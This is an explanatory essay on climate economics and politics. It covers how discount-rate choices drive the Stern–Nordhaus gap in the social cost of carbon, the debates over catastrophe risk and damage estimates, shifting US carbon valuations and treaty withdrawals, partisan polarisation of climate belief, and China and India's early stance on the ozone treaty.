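The social cost of carbon is the money value of all the damage that one more tonne of emissions causes. Stern put it at $85 per tonne of carbon dioxide if emissions continued unchecked, and at $25 to $30 on his recommended path. Nordhaus's recommended price for 2005 was $27 per tonne of carbon, or about $7.40 per tonne of carbon dioxide, because a tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide. On their recommended paths, Stern's price was therefore three to four times Nordhaus's.

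### How discounting produces the gap

Most of the damage from a tonne emitted today comes decades or centuries later. Its present value depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce future costs and benefits. They often calculate it with a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and δ (delta) is pure time preference, the rate at which people's welfare counts for less merely because they live later. The term η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. If η is 1, a dollar adds half as much welfare for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. The product ηg discounts the future because people will probably be richer then.

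Stern: 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%
Nordhaus: 1.5% + 2 × 2% = 5.5%

If climate change does $1 trillion of damage a century from now, the present value of that damage is $1 trillion divided by (1 + r)^100, where r is the annual discount rate. Stern's rate gives a divisor of about 4 and a present value of $249 billion, while Nordhaus's gives a divisor of about 211 and a present value of $4.7 billion. A government using Stern's rate would therefore pay up to 53 times as much to prevent the damage as one using Nordhaus's.

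δ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, although the dispute is often described as one about δ. The rest comes from η and g. If Stern had used Nordhaus's δ and kept his own values for η and g, his rate would have been 2.8% and the damage would have been worth about $63 billion. Better forecasting could in principle settle the disagreement about growth, but not the one about δ.

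Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, argued that Stern's case for drastic early action depended decisively on combining a near-zero δ with a particular η. In his DICE model, Stern's values raised the carbon price about tenfold. When Nordhaus kept δ near zero but raised η to about 3, so that the model again matched real returns on investment, the price returned to roughly its original level.

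Critics objected to more than Stern's discount rate. Tol and Yohe (2006) called the low rate debatable, but saved the phrase "substandard analysis" for two other choices. They said that he had counted risk twice, and that he had assumed societies would stay equally vulnerable to climate change for two centuries or more. The second objection is strong if countries grow richer, since rich countries can afford sea walls and air conditioning.

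### Ethics or market rates

The ethical case for a low δ is that a person's date of birth is no reason to care less about their suffering. Ramsey thought discounting later people's welfare was indefensible. Stern set δ slightly above zero, at 0.1% a year, only because a disaster might wipe out humanity. That rate implies about a 10% chance of extinction within a century. At Nordhaus's 1.5%, welfare a century from now counts for about 23% as much as the same welfare today.

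Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, replied that Stern had ignored a respectable alternative, agent-relative ethics, under which people may properly give more weight to those closest to them, as parents do with their children. They traced this view to David Hume and thought it probably matched public attitudes around the world. An elected government can hardly ignore a popular view, even though popularity does not make it right. The same reasoning would also let a government give less weight to foreigners, who suffer much of the damage from any one country's emissions.

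Nordhaus chose his values so that the model would reproduce the returns investors actually earned. If capital earns 5.5% a year, $4.7 billion invested today grows to $1 trillion in a century. Spending $249 billion now to prevent $1 trillion of damage would then leave later generations worse off than investing the money for them. Low values of δ and η also have odd implications elsewhere. The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta showed that in a simple economy where capital earns 4%, Stern's values would require people to save 97.5% of their income. (Technical progress, which that economy lacks, would bring the figure down a good deal.)

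But the investment argument works only if somebody sets the money aside and successive governments leave it alone for a hundred years. It is also unclear which market rate to use, because shares have earned far more than safe government bonds. And people not yet born do not trade in any of these markets.

Stern (2014), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, blamed errors about discounting partly on such problems with market information and partly on too little attention to how large the damage might be. The size of the damage matters because g is uncertain. If warming made consumption shrink by 1% a year, even Nordhaus's η of 2, combined with Stern's δ, would give a discount rate of −1.9%. Future losses would count for more than present ones because the people suffering them would be poorer.

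### Weitzman's argument about catastrophe

Martin Weitzman of Harvard did not fully agree with either man. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he was sceptical of Stern's formal analysis but thought economists were much less sure of the right discount rate than they admitted. Uncertainty about the rate lowers the effective rate for the distant future. Suppose Stern's and Nordhaus's rates are equally likely to be correct. The expected present value of the $1 trillion is then halfway between $249 billion and $4.7 billion, or about $127 billion. A single rate of 2.1% gives the same value, and it is well below the two rates' average of 3.45%.

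Weitzman's larger argument was about extreme warming. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he gave equal weight to 22 studies of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and estimated about a 5% chance of more than 7°C and about a 1% chance of more than 10°C. He then allowed for warming that releases further greenhouse gases from thawing soils. Because this feedback increases extreme warming far more than moderate warming, the 5% and 1% thresholds rose to 11.5°C and 22.6°C. He rounded these to 10°C and 20°C and called them "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

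Weitzman's theory does not depend on those figures. A probability distribution has a fat tail if the chance of an extreme outcome shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets worse. Weitzman argued that the distributions for catastrophes tend to have fat tails because people have never observed a catastrophe and must estimate the spread of outcomes from limited experience. In his model, the harm grows faster than the probability falls, so the expected loss has no limit, a result he called the dismal theorem. To get a usable answer, he capped the loss by putting a value on civilisation, much as governments put a value on a human life when they assess safety rules. The answer depends heavily on that cap. On this view, climate policy is closer to buying insurance against disaster than to comparing gradual losses, and the discount rate matters less.

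Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepted that rare events could matter greatly but thought the theorem depended on very strong assumptions, including that the harm becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. If that were so, the world would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny its chance of hitting the Earth, and no society behaves like that.

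He also showed that a fat tail alone is not enough to make the expected loss infinite. In a simplified version, the probability of very low consumption *c* falls in proportion to cᵏ, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. The expected loss is finite as long as η is less than k + 2. For example, it is finite when k is 1.5 and η is 2.5, but infinite when k is 1 and η is 3.5. By this test, neither Stern's η of 1 nor Nordhaus's 2 could produce an infinite loss. But the theorem's conditions are harder to meet in this version than in Weitzman's, which placed the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption.

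Nordhaus's most practical objection was that the theorem does not include policies. A government choosing how far to cut emissions needs to know how much each cut reduces the risk. If nothing can prevent the worst outcomes, they should not affect the choice. He also concluded that nobody had yet found "a loaded gun". He argued that evidence from past climates puts an upper limit on warming, and that the distribution of historical collapses in consumption does not have tails fat enough for the theorem to apply.

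Weitzman and Nordhaus had been arguing for some time by then. Weitzman had circulated *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* in March 2009. By 2011 he was writing that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technicalities. This was a sensible retreat, because a serious chance of enormous losses is enough to justify insurance, even if the losses are not infinite.

Later science has weakened Weitzman's numbers. The IPCC now considers it "very likely" that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause 2°C to 5°C of warming, which leaves roughly a 5% chance of more than 5°C, instead of more than 7°C. With this lower figure, his feedback formula gives a 5% chance of more than about 7°C, down from 11.5°C. A physical assessment could narrow this part of the dispute, although 7°C would still be catastrophic.

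### Closer on discounting, further apart on damage

Economists have since moved towards lower discount rates. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed about 200 experts on discounting. The median recommended rate was 2%, and more than nine in ten were comfortable with some rate between 1 and 3%, a range that includes Stern's 1.4% and is well below Nordhaus's 5.5%. At 2%, the $1 trillion of damage is worth $138 billion today, which is much closer to Stern's figure. The experts agreed less on δ and η than on the rate these produced.

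In *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues (2020) revised the 2016 version of DICE, in which the best policy let warming reach about 3.5°C by 2100. They updated its climate science and damage estimates, allowed for removing carbon dioxide from the air, and used the surveyed experts' views on discounting. Under about three-quarters of those views, the best policy kept warming below 2°C. The economic method that had supported Nordhaus's slow path could therefore also support the Paris Agreement.

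Nordhaus also revised his estimates, but by less. In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) raised their estimate of the damage from 3°C of warming to about 3% of world output, from about 2% in the 2016 version. They put the social cost of carbon in 2020 at $66 per tonne of carbon dioxide without new policies, and at $50 on their best path. Warming on that path still exceeded 2.5°C, partly because their discount rate remained around 4%.

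Estimates of the damage have spread much further apart. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, calculated that each degree of global warming lowers world output by 12%, which implied a social cost of carbon of more than $1,000 per tonne. They compared past output with swings in average global temperature, where most earlier studies had used local temperatures. Global swings coincide with more extreme heat, wind and rain, so the method may catch harm that others missed. But the past swings were small and brief, and economies may adapt better to slow warming. Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024) combined evidence from many earlier estimates and found an average of $283 per tonne.

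In a prominent 2024 paper, *The economic commitment of climate change*, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz used records from more than 1,600 regions to project that warming would make world income 19% lower by mid-century than it would otherwise have been. Other economists then found that faulty figures for Uzbekistan had a large influence on the results. Excluding Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz retracted the paper in December 2025. Their revised version gives a mid-century loss of 17%, close to the original, but with a wider range of uncertainty. A global estimate should not depend so heavily on one country's data, though the retraction is not evidence that damage will be small.

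In 2006 economists disagreed mainly about how much to care about future losses, a question no measurement can answer. They now disagree at least as much about how warming affects output, and better data could in time reduce that disagreement.

### The price of a tonne in Washington

Governments have to make these choices too. In 2006 the British Treasury's rules set a starting discount rate of 3.5% for public projects, two and a half times the rate in the review it had commissioned. The US record is fuller because federal agencies must usually weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. In 2007 a federal appeals court told the government that the value of cutting carbon emissions, whatever it was, was not zero. The Obama administration then set up an interagency group to calculate the value.

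| Estimate | Dollars per tonne of CO₂ | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama administration, 2010 | 21 (2010 emissions) | 3% | Worldwide |
| Obama administration, 2016 | 42 (2020 emissions) | 3% | Worldwide |
| First Trump administration | about 1 to 7 (2020 emissions) | 7% and 3% | United States only |
| Biden administration, 2021 | 51 (2020 emissions) | 3% | Worldwide |
| EPA, 2023 | 190 (2020 emissions) | 2% | Worldwide |

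The 2010 and 2016 figures are in 2007 dollars, and the last two are in 2020 dollars. Biden's $51 was Obama's $42 adjusted for inflation.

The first Trump administration abolished the interagency group in 2017, but its agencies kept using the same three computer models. They cut the value by about six-sevenths by counting only damage inside the United States, and cut it further by adding a 7% discount rate. They did not change the models' physical science or their assumptions about how warming harms economies. Someone who saw only the new figure might have concluded that the government no longer believed in the danger, even though its own calculation still showed harm.

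In the worked example's terms, the change replaced the benefit to all countries with *b*, the benefit to one country acting alone. A government that counts only domestic damage calculates as a free-rider does. One defence of this is that Americans pay for American regulations. The usual defence of the worldwide figure is partly ethical and partly the strategic point that Americans gain when other governments count the harm their emissions do to the United States.

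The EPA's $190 estimate came from newer damage studies as well as a lower discount rate. The agency also published estimates of $120 at a 2.5% discount rate and $340 at 1.5%, so lowering the rate by one percentage point nearly tripled the result.

In January 2025, on the first day of his second term, Trump disbanded the group again and withdrew its estimates. He also ordered the EPA to consider dropping the social cost of carbon. His first administration had put a low monetary value on greenhouse gas damage. In May 2025 the White House office that reviews regulations told agencies to stop putting any monetary value on it unless a law plainly required one.

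### The same warming, unequal losses

Climate damage also falls unevenly across countries, which a world total does not show. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015), in *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production*, compared countries' growth in warmer and cooler years. They found that output was highest at an average annual temperature of about 13°C, so warming tends to help cold countries at first and to harm hot ones. They projected that, with unchecked emissions, 77% of countries would be poorer by 2100 than without warming.

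In *Country-level social cost of carbon* (2018), Ricke, Drouet and colleagues used such results to divide the social cost of carbon among countries. They estimated that each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted anywhere cost India about $86, the United States $48 and Saudi Arabia $47. The figure was negative for Canada, Russia and northern Europe, meaning they would gain. The world total was $417, which is high because the method assumes that a hot year slows growth permanently. If economies recover, all the figures shrink. The study also left out many kinds of harm, including damage that crosses borders through trade or migration, so Russia's apparent gain is especially doubtful.

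On these figures, an American government that counted only its own losses would pay up to $48 to avoid a tonne of emissions, although avoiding that tonne would save the world nearly nine times as much. India has more to gain from emissions cuts than any other country, but even India would receive only about a fifth of the benefit of its own cuts. Saudi Arabia has resisted IPCC findings despite its large expected loss, so vulnerability alone is a poor predictor of what a government will argue.

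Dollar totals also give less weight to harm in poor countries, where people have fewer dollars to lose. If one person has a tenth of another's income, a dollar lost by the poorer person counts ten times as much when η is 1, and a hundred times as much when η is 2, the value Nordhaus used. Nordhaus used η to compare people living at different times but not to compare rich and poor people alive today. He discounted the future so heavily because of his high η, but if he had also used it to compare rich and poor, his estimate of the damage from warming in poor countries would have been much higher.

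## Partisan division in the United States and its withdrawals from climate agreements

Every president since Obama has changed both the official estimate of the cost of a tonne of carbon emissions and the country's membership in the Paris Agreement. American agencies funded much of the research behind the ozone and climate assessments. Yet the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, has left the Paris Agreement twice and is now leaving the UN climate convention, under which both treaties were adopted. Better evidence might reverse these decisions if disbelief in the science caused them, but if the main reasons were cost or fairness, the United States might have stayed out even if every American had accepted the IPCC's findings.

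### From the Senate vote to the rejection of Kyoto

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that required rich countries to limit emissions unless developing countries took on commitments in the same period. These objections were about cost and fairness. The resolution did not dispute the science, although its sponsors disagreed about it. Byrd took the risk of warming seriously, while Hagel doubted that scientists had settled the question.

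Most senators thought the Kyoto Protocol met neither condition. It would have required the United States to cut its emissions to 7% below their 1990 level, with no comparable requirement for China or India. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate.

George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in a letter to four Republican senators in March 2001. He wrote that it exempted 80% of the world and would seriously harm the economy, and cited the Senate's 95–0 vote. In the same letter he dropped a campaign promise to regulate carbon dioxide from power plants, partly because of the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge" about the causes of climate change and its solutions.

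His White House then asked the National Academy of Sciences what was known about climate change. A group of eleven scientists answered within a month. Its chair was Ralph Cicerone, who had worked on chlorine and ozone in the 1970s, and its members included Sherwood Rowland, who had helped identify the danger of CFCs, and Richard Lindzen, a prominent critic of forecasts of large warming. They wrote that the recent warming was "likely mostly due to human activities", though natural variability might account for a significant part. They considered the IPCC's scientific chapters sound but thought its Summary for Policymakers put less emphasis on the reasons for uncertainty than the chapters did.

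On 11 June Bush told the public that the planet was warming and that, according to the Academy, the increase in greenhouse gases was largely due to human activity. He left open how much of the warming people had caused, and he still called Kyoto "fatally flawed". His government had requested the Academy's assessment, but he publicly accepted only part of it, and American policy on the treaty did not change. His objections about fairness and cost would have applied even if he had accepted all of it.

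### In and out of Paris

The Paris Agreement was meant to avoid the Senate's objections by having China and India make pledges too and letting each country set its own. Obama joined without a Senate vote, relying on the UN climate convention, which the Senate had already approved.

Donald Trump announced the first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in June 2017. He said the agreement would cost 2.7 million American jobs by 2025 while letting China and India expand their use of coal, and that leaving would reassert American sovereignty. He also said it would lower temperatures in 2100 by only 0.2°C, but he did not dispute that people were warming the planet. The MIT researchers whose work he was using objected that 0.2°C was the reduction from the Paris pledges relative to earlier pledges. They had estimated a reduction of 0.6 to 1.1°C relative to no climate policy.

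The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 4 November 2020, according to 21st Century Chronicle, and lasted less than four months. Harvard EELP, an environmental law programme, records that the United States rejoined under Joe Biden on 19 February 2021 and that he pledged to cut emissions by 50 to 52% from their 2005 level by 2030. He later promised a cut of 61 to 66% by 2035.

Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office. A White House spokesperson, quoted in Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026), said that the agreement had "undermined American values and priorities", wasted taxpayers' money and held back growth. Trump called it very unfair to America. That claim is hard to defend in light of past emissions. In AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026), scientists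 attribute nearly a quarter of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1850 to the United States.

### The order of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies, including the UN climate convention and the IPCC. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the same reason for leaving all of them, that membership is "contrary to the interests of the United States". Because the list also includes bodies such as the International Cotton Advisory Committee and a forum of European road laboratories, readers cannot infer a view of climate science from the order.

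The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), objects to lost sovereignty, wasted taxes and "radical climate policies". Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, came closest to a scientific objection when he listed "climate orthodoxy" among the faults of such organisations, in a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post. The phrase suggests that the consensus is dogma, but Rubio did not name any finding he thought was wrong.

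| Decision | Doubt about science | Cost | Fairness | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate resolution, 1997 | None | Serious harm to the economy | No commitments for developing countries | None |
| Bush on Kyoto, 2001 | Incomplete knowledge of causes and solutions | Serious harm to the economy | China and India exempt | None |
| Trump on Paris, 2017 | None about the cause of warming | Lost jobs and output | China and India free to expand coal | Yes |
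| Trump on Paris, 2025–2026 | None | Wasted taxes, slower growth | "Very unfair" to America | Yes |
| Trump on the convention and IPCC, 2026 | "Climate orthodoxy" | Wasted taxes | None | Main reason |

The stated reasons include cost every time, and doubt about the science is never the main one. But stated reasons are poor evidence of belief. OKDIARIO's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027* notes that Trump has repeatedly called climate change a scam. He may well have left because he thinks there is no danger, and given reasons that more voters share. This explanation is much less plausible for Bush and the 1997 Senate, because both said they wanted some kind of action on climate change.

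### Where the United States stands in December 2026

The United States has been outside the Paris Agreement since 27 January 2026, a year after it gave notice, according to the United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d* (2025). It is still a party to the climate convention, but on 27 February 2026 it gave notice that it would withdraw. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7* (2026). The IPCC has no treaty to leave, so withdrawing from it means that the government stops sending delegates and money. American scientists can still work on its reports because observer organisations may nominate authors.

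The US government had in practice left before its withdrawals took legal effect. It sent no delegates to the 2025 climate summit in Brazil. Newsmax reports that the State Department closed its climate office and that the EPA withheld national emissions data from the UN for the first time. The United States usually pays about a fifth of the convention's core budget. Sengupta writes in *What is the UNFCCC and why is the US pulling out?* that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, covered that share when the government stopped paying.

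Returning will be harder than it was in 2021. A country must belong to the convention before it can join the Paris Agreement, so from February 2027 a new president would have to rejoin the convention first. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate*, George H. W. Bush championed the convention in 1992, and the Senate's unanimous approval made the United States the first industrialised country to ratify it. Sengupta reports that some experts think a president could rely on that approval to rejoin. Others think two-thirds of the Senate would have to vote for it again, which neither party could deliver alone.

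### How voters in the two parties moved apart

In Gallup polls from around the time of the Senate's 1997 vote, roughly half of Republicans and half of Democrats said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about 76% of Democrats but only about 42% of Republicans said so. Gallup found an even larger gap over the cause in 2018, when 89% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans attributed the warming mainly to human activity.

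In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Democrats who called climate change a major threat to the country rose from 58% to 78% in the decade to 2022, while the share of Republicans barely changed, from 22% to 23%. The partisan gap on this question therefore widened while the IPCC's statement on human influence was becoming firmer, and almost all of the widening came from Democrats becoming more worried.

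The polls also show that the parties had not yet diverged at the time of the 95–0 vote, so polarisation cannot have caused it. Polarisation is a much better explanation of why the country has since joined and left the same agreement twice.

### Party leaders and organised doubt

One explanation of the division is that voters follow cues from politicians they support. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly measure of public concern about climate change. They compared it with extreme weather, scientific publications, press coverage, the economy, and politicians' statements and votes. Politicians' statements and votes and the state of the economy best predicted changes in concern. Extreme weather had no significant effect, and new scientific information had only a small one.

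Politicians also follow voters, however, so a correlation over time does not show who led whom. The simplest explanation, that Republican leaders persuaded their voters to doubt climate change, also does not fit the dates well. The gap between the parties' voters was already wide in 2008, when the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, was campaigning for a limit on carbon emissions. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of news coverage and found that Democratic politicians appeared in it more than Republican sceptics. They argue that many Republicans became doubtful because Democrats had made the issue their own. Al Gore, the Democratic presidential candidate in 2000, was by then its best-known advocate. If this argument is right, a leader who publicises an assessment may reduce belief in it among the other party's voters.

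Industry provided many of the arguments for doubt. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby, drafted a plan defining "victory" as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes compared what the oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, wrote for different readers between 1977 and 2014. Of the documents that took a position, about 80% of the internal ones acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, compared with 12% of the newspaper advertisements written as opinion pieces. Doubt was expressed in 81% of those advertisements.

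This is strong evidence that a company published doubts its own staff mostly did not share, but it does not show how many readers changed their minds. Comparisons between countries help a little with that question. Matthew Hornsey, Emily Harris and Kelly Fielding surveyed people in about 25 countries and found that conservatives were consistently more sceptical of climate change in only some of them. The link between conservatism and scepticism was strongest in the United States and generally stronger where emissions per person were high. That fits the idea that sceptical campaigns do best where an industry can fund them, although voters in such countries also have more to lose from emissions cuts.

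### Identity or trust

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, offers a psychological explanation. One person's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate, but someone who disagrees with their group about it can lose friends and standing. People therefore have a reason, which they usually don't notice, to interpret evidence in ways that fit their group's views. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition.

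In 2012, Kahan and his colleagues tested about 1,540 American adults on scientific literacy and skill with numbers, and sorted them by whether they valued hierarchy and self-reliance or equality and collective responsibility. The two groups differed most in their worry about climate change among the people with the highest scores, who should have agreed most if Americans disagreed because they lacked knowledge. Those who valued hierarchy and self-reliance were less worried the higher they scored, while the others were slightly more worried. In an earlier experiment, people were much more likely to accept an imaginary scientist with excellent credentials as an expert when he took their own group's side on climate change.

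James Druckman and Mary McGrath replied in 2019 that people who only want to be right could produce the same results if they trust different sources. Suppose two people each think the probability that a danger is real is 0.5, and then read a scientific report that it is. The first thinks scientists would write such a report 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not, so her probability should rise to 0.9. The second agrees about the 90% but thinks scientists would write the report 80% of the time even without any danger, because alarm brings funding. His probability should rise only to about 0.53. Both would be reasoning correctly, without trying to protect an identity.

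The objection also applies to Kahan's two experiments. Someone who distrusts climate scientists may sensibly conclude that an author who agrees with them is less reliable. Well-informed people have a clearer idea of which sources their side trusts, so those on opposite sides can disagree more than less informed people do.

Most studies cannot distinguish the two explanations, but which one is right affects what might change Republicans' views. If the problem is trust, a source they trust should be able to persuade them. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested this by showing online videos in two competitive congressional districts, with speakers such as a retired general and a former Republican congressman. Republicans there became several percentage points more likely to accept that warming is happening and harmful. This result also fits Kahan's account, since agreeing with a general or a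 Republican threatens a conservative's identity less than agreeing with Gore.

Kahan has also questioned whether surveys measure belief. When he asked people what climate scientists think, instead of what they themselves believe, much of the partisan difference disappeared. He concluded that answers to the usual question show which political side people are on. Gallup's data suggest that Democrats and Republicans do differ in what they know about scientific opinion. In 2018, 86% of Democrats but only 42% of Republicans said that most scientists believed global warming was occurring.

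### Telling people that scientists agree

If people underestimate how much scientists agree, correcting them might change their other beliefs. In a study published in 2024, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested this with 10,527 people recruited online in 27 countries. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second also read that 88% agree it is a crisis. The control group read neither message.

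The first message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate effect (a standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread). It changed their own beliefs about whether climate change is real and caused by people much less, by between 0.06 and 0.10. Worry rose by about 0.05, and the message did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that scientists see a crisis did not further change people's own views.

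The message worked better on people who leaned right or had little trust in climate scientists, mainly because their initial beliefs were less accurate. This result counts against the strong form of Kahan's argument, in which a message that threatens a group's identity makes its members hold their views more firmly. It also fits poorly with an explanation based wholly on distrust, since people who thought scientists dishonest should have disregarded the 97% figure.

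The experimenters gave volunteers one short message and measured its effect immediately, so the lasting effect may be even smaller. Hearing the message repeatedly from trusted people could make the effect larger. The message had the largest effect on people's knowledge of what scientists think, a smaller effect on whether they believed it, and the smallest on their support for action.

### The 2025 dispute over official science

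American climate regulation rests on the Clean Air Act, which requires the EPA to control vehicle emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare. Congress used almost the same words for CFCs in 1977. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that the act covers greenhouse gases. Two years later the EPA found that six of them endanger health and welfare. According to Courthouse News, federal courts repeatedly upheld this endangerment finding, and Trump kept it throughout his first term.

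On 29 July 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal it. The same day the Energy Department published a report by four scientists and an economist whom the energy secretary had chosen, all known as critics of mainstream climate science. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that climate models exaggerate the warming, that it might do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that American cuts would have "undetectably small" direct effects on the global climate. Of these three arguments, only the first disputes a physical finding. The second is about damage, and the third would be true of almost any country's cuts taken alone. The third describes the situation of the country with *b* = 2 in the worked example, but it is presented as a reason for that country to do nothing.

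More than 85 scientists wrote a rebuttal of over 400 pages, accusing the five of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting other people's research. In September the National Academies, which include the Academy of Sciences, published their own review, concluding that the 2009 finding "was accurate, has stood the test of time" and now had even stronger evidence behind it. The Academies paid for this review themselves, whereas in 2001 the White House had asked for the Academy's opinion.

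The EPA completed the repeal on 12 February 2026 and also abolished all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. By then it no longer claimed to rely on the Energy Department's report. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* describes the final rationale as mainly legal, based on the argument that the act gives the agency no power to set vehicle standards to address global climate change. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, a blog post hostile to the finding, quotes the repeal's opponents as saying that the department had disbanded the five-member group and that a federal court had found violations of transparency laws. Menton considers the group's members among the best people in the field.

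The EPA also argued that regulating vehicles would be futile. According to its press release, quoted in Wojick's *Trump EPA Has Mounted Some Truly Elegant Arguments For Repeal*, even eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would have "no material impact on global climate indicators through 2100". This claim concerns only how much American vehicles add to the danger, though Wojick, who supports the repeal, takes it as a finding that there is no danger. The EPA said it had used the same types of models as earlier administrations, so it was relying on mainstream climate science to argue that one country's vehicles have little effect on the climate.

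The agency may have put the law first for two reasons. Judges would have examined a scientific case closely, and the Academies had just rejected that case. A legal victory would also last longer. A later EPA could reverse a scientific judgement after another review, but if the Supreme Court decided that the agency lacked the power, only Congress could restore it.

That victory is uncertain. *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) argues that the 2007 decision rules out the EPA's reading of the act and calls the agency's ways around that decision "wholly unpersuasive". This view deserves extra weight because it comes from a law professor who once drafted a brief arguing for the EPA's reading and would prefer that reading to be right.

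The repeal is in force while the federal appeals court in Washington considers challenges from states, cities, health organisations and some industry groups. The Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* records that on 5 October 2026 the court refused to suspend the repeal. The court also refused to pause the case while the EPA reviewed requests to reconsider the repeal, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments. By late November the database listed no decision on whether the repeal is lawful.

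### A belief that changes with elections

Between 2021 and 2025, the American government officially went from treating climate change as an emergency to calling it a scam. Voters' views changed far less. Opinion among each party's supporters is fairly stable, and a close election decides which party's leaders speak for the country. Describing the United States as having one risk belief that rises and falls as evidence arrives is therefore misleading.

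The average of the two parties' beliefs does not predict what the country will do either. Suppose one party's presidents give a harm a probability of 0.9, the other's give it 0.2, and the threshold for acting is 0.5. A government that held the average belief, 0.55, would always act, but a country whose parties alternate in power would act about half the time. Much of what it did in those years would be wasted, because power stations and car factories last for decades and firms will not invest heavily to meet a rule they expect the next president to cancel.

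The United States has had four policies on carbon emissions from power stations in eleven years, even as the physical finding behind them became firmer. The Obama administration issued carbon rules in 2015, and the first Trump administration replaced them with narrower ones in 2019. Biden's EPA issued stricter rules in 2024. According to Mondaq's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026), the second Trump administration repealed much of the 2024 version on 17 September 2026, mostly on grounds of cost and technical feasibility, and proposed to remove the rest.

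Ozone policy avoided this partisan division partly because of its timing. Congress had written a low standard of proof into law in 1977, Reagan settled a dispute among his officials in favour of the treaty, and support for controls was not yet tied to one party. The main American climate commitments have rested on presidential decisions and an agency's interpretation of a general law, both of which the next president can try to reverse.

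Other governments have to allow for this partisan division when they negotiate. An American pledge for 2035 covers at least two more presidential elections, so its value to them depends on who wins as well as on what the current president believes. Just Security, a legal journal, says the exit from the convention shows how volatile American foreign policy has become. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, speaking at the climate summit in Antalya in November 2026, said her party's gains in the midterm elections were a chance to start working towards rejoining. She acknowledged that partners' trust had suffered, and she thought the United States could not lead on climate again before a Democratic president took office in 2029.

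## China and India: from disputing the science to disputing the shares

American governments have reversed their official view of climate change after elections, but China and India have been steadier. The two countries now produce about 40% of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Both stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first, and for two decades both refused any limit on their greenhouse gas emissions. There is little sign that they did so because they doubted the science. On ozone, both governments argued almost entirely about money, technology and fairness.

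### Why they stayed out of the ozone treaty

India did not attend the Montreal conference of September 1987, and China did not sign the treaty there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but only if they used no more than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records one delegate's complaint that this held poor countries to a level 70% below that of rich ones. If that figure is right, rich countries used about 1 kilogram per person and could still use about half a kilogram after their 50% cut, while a poor country could never exceed 0.3 kilograms and would later have to halve that.

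*Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) reports that developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of its CFCs. China had twelve CFC factories by 1989 and India had four. Both governments wanted refrigerators for their people and thought those who had caused the damage should pay to repair it.

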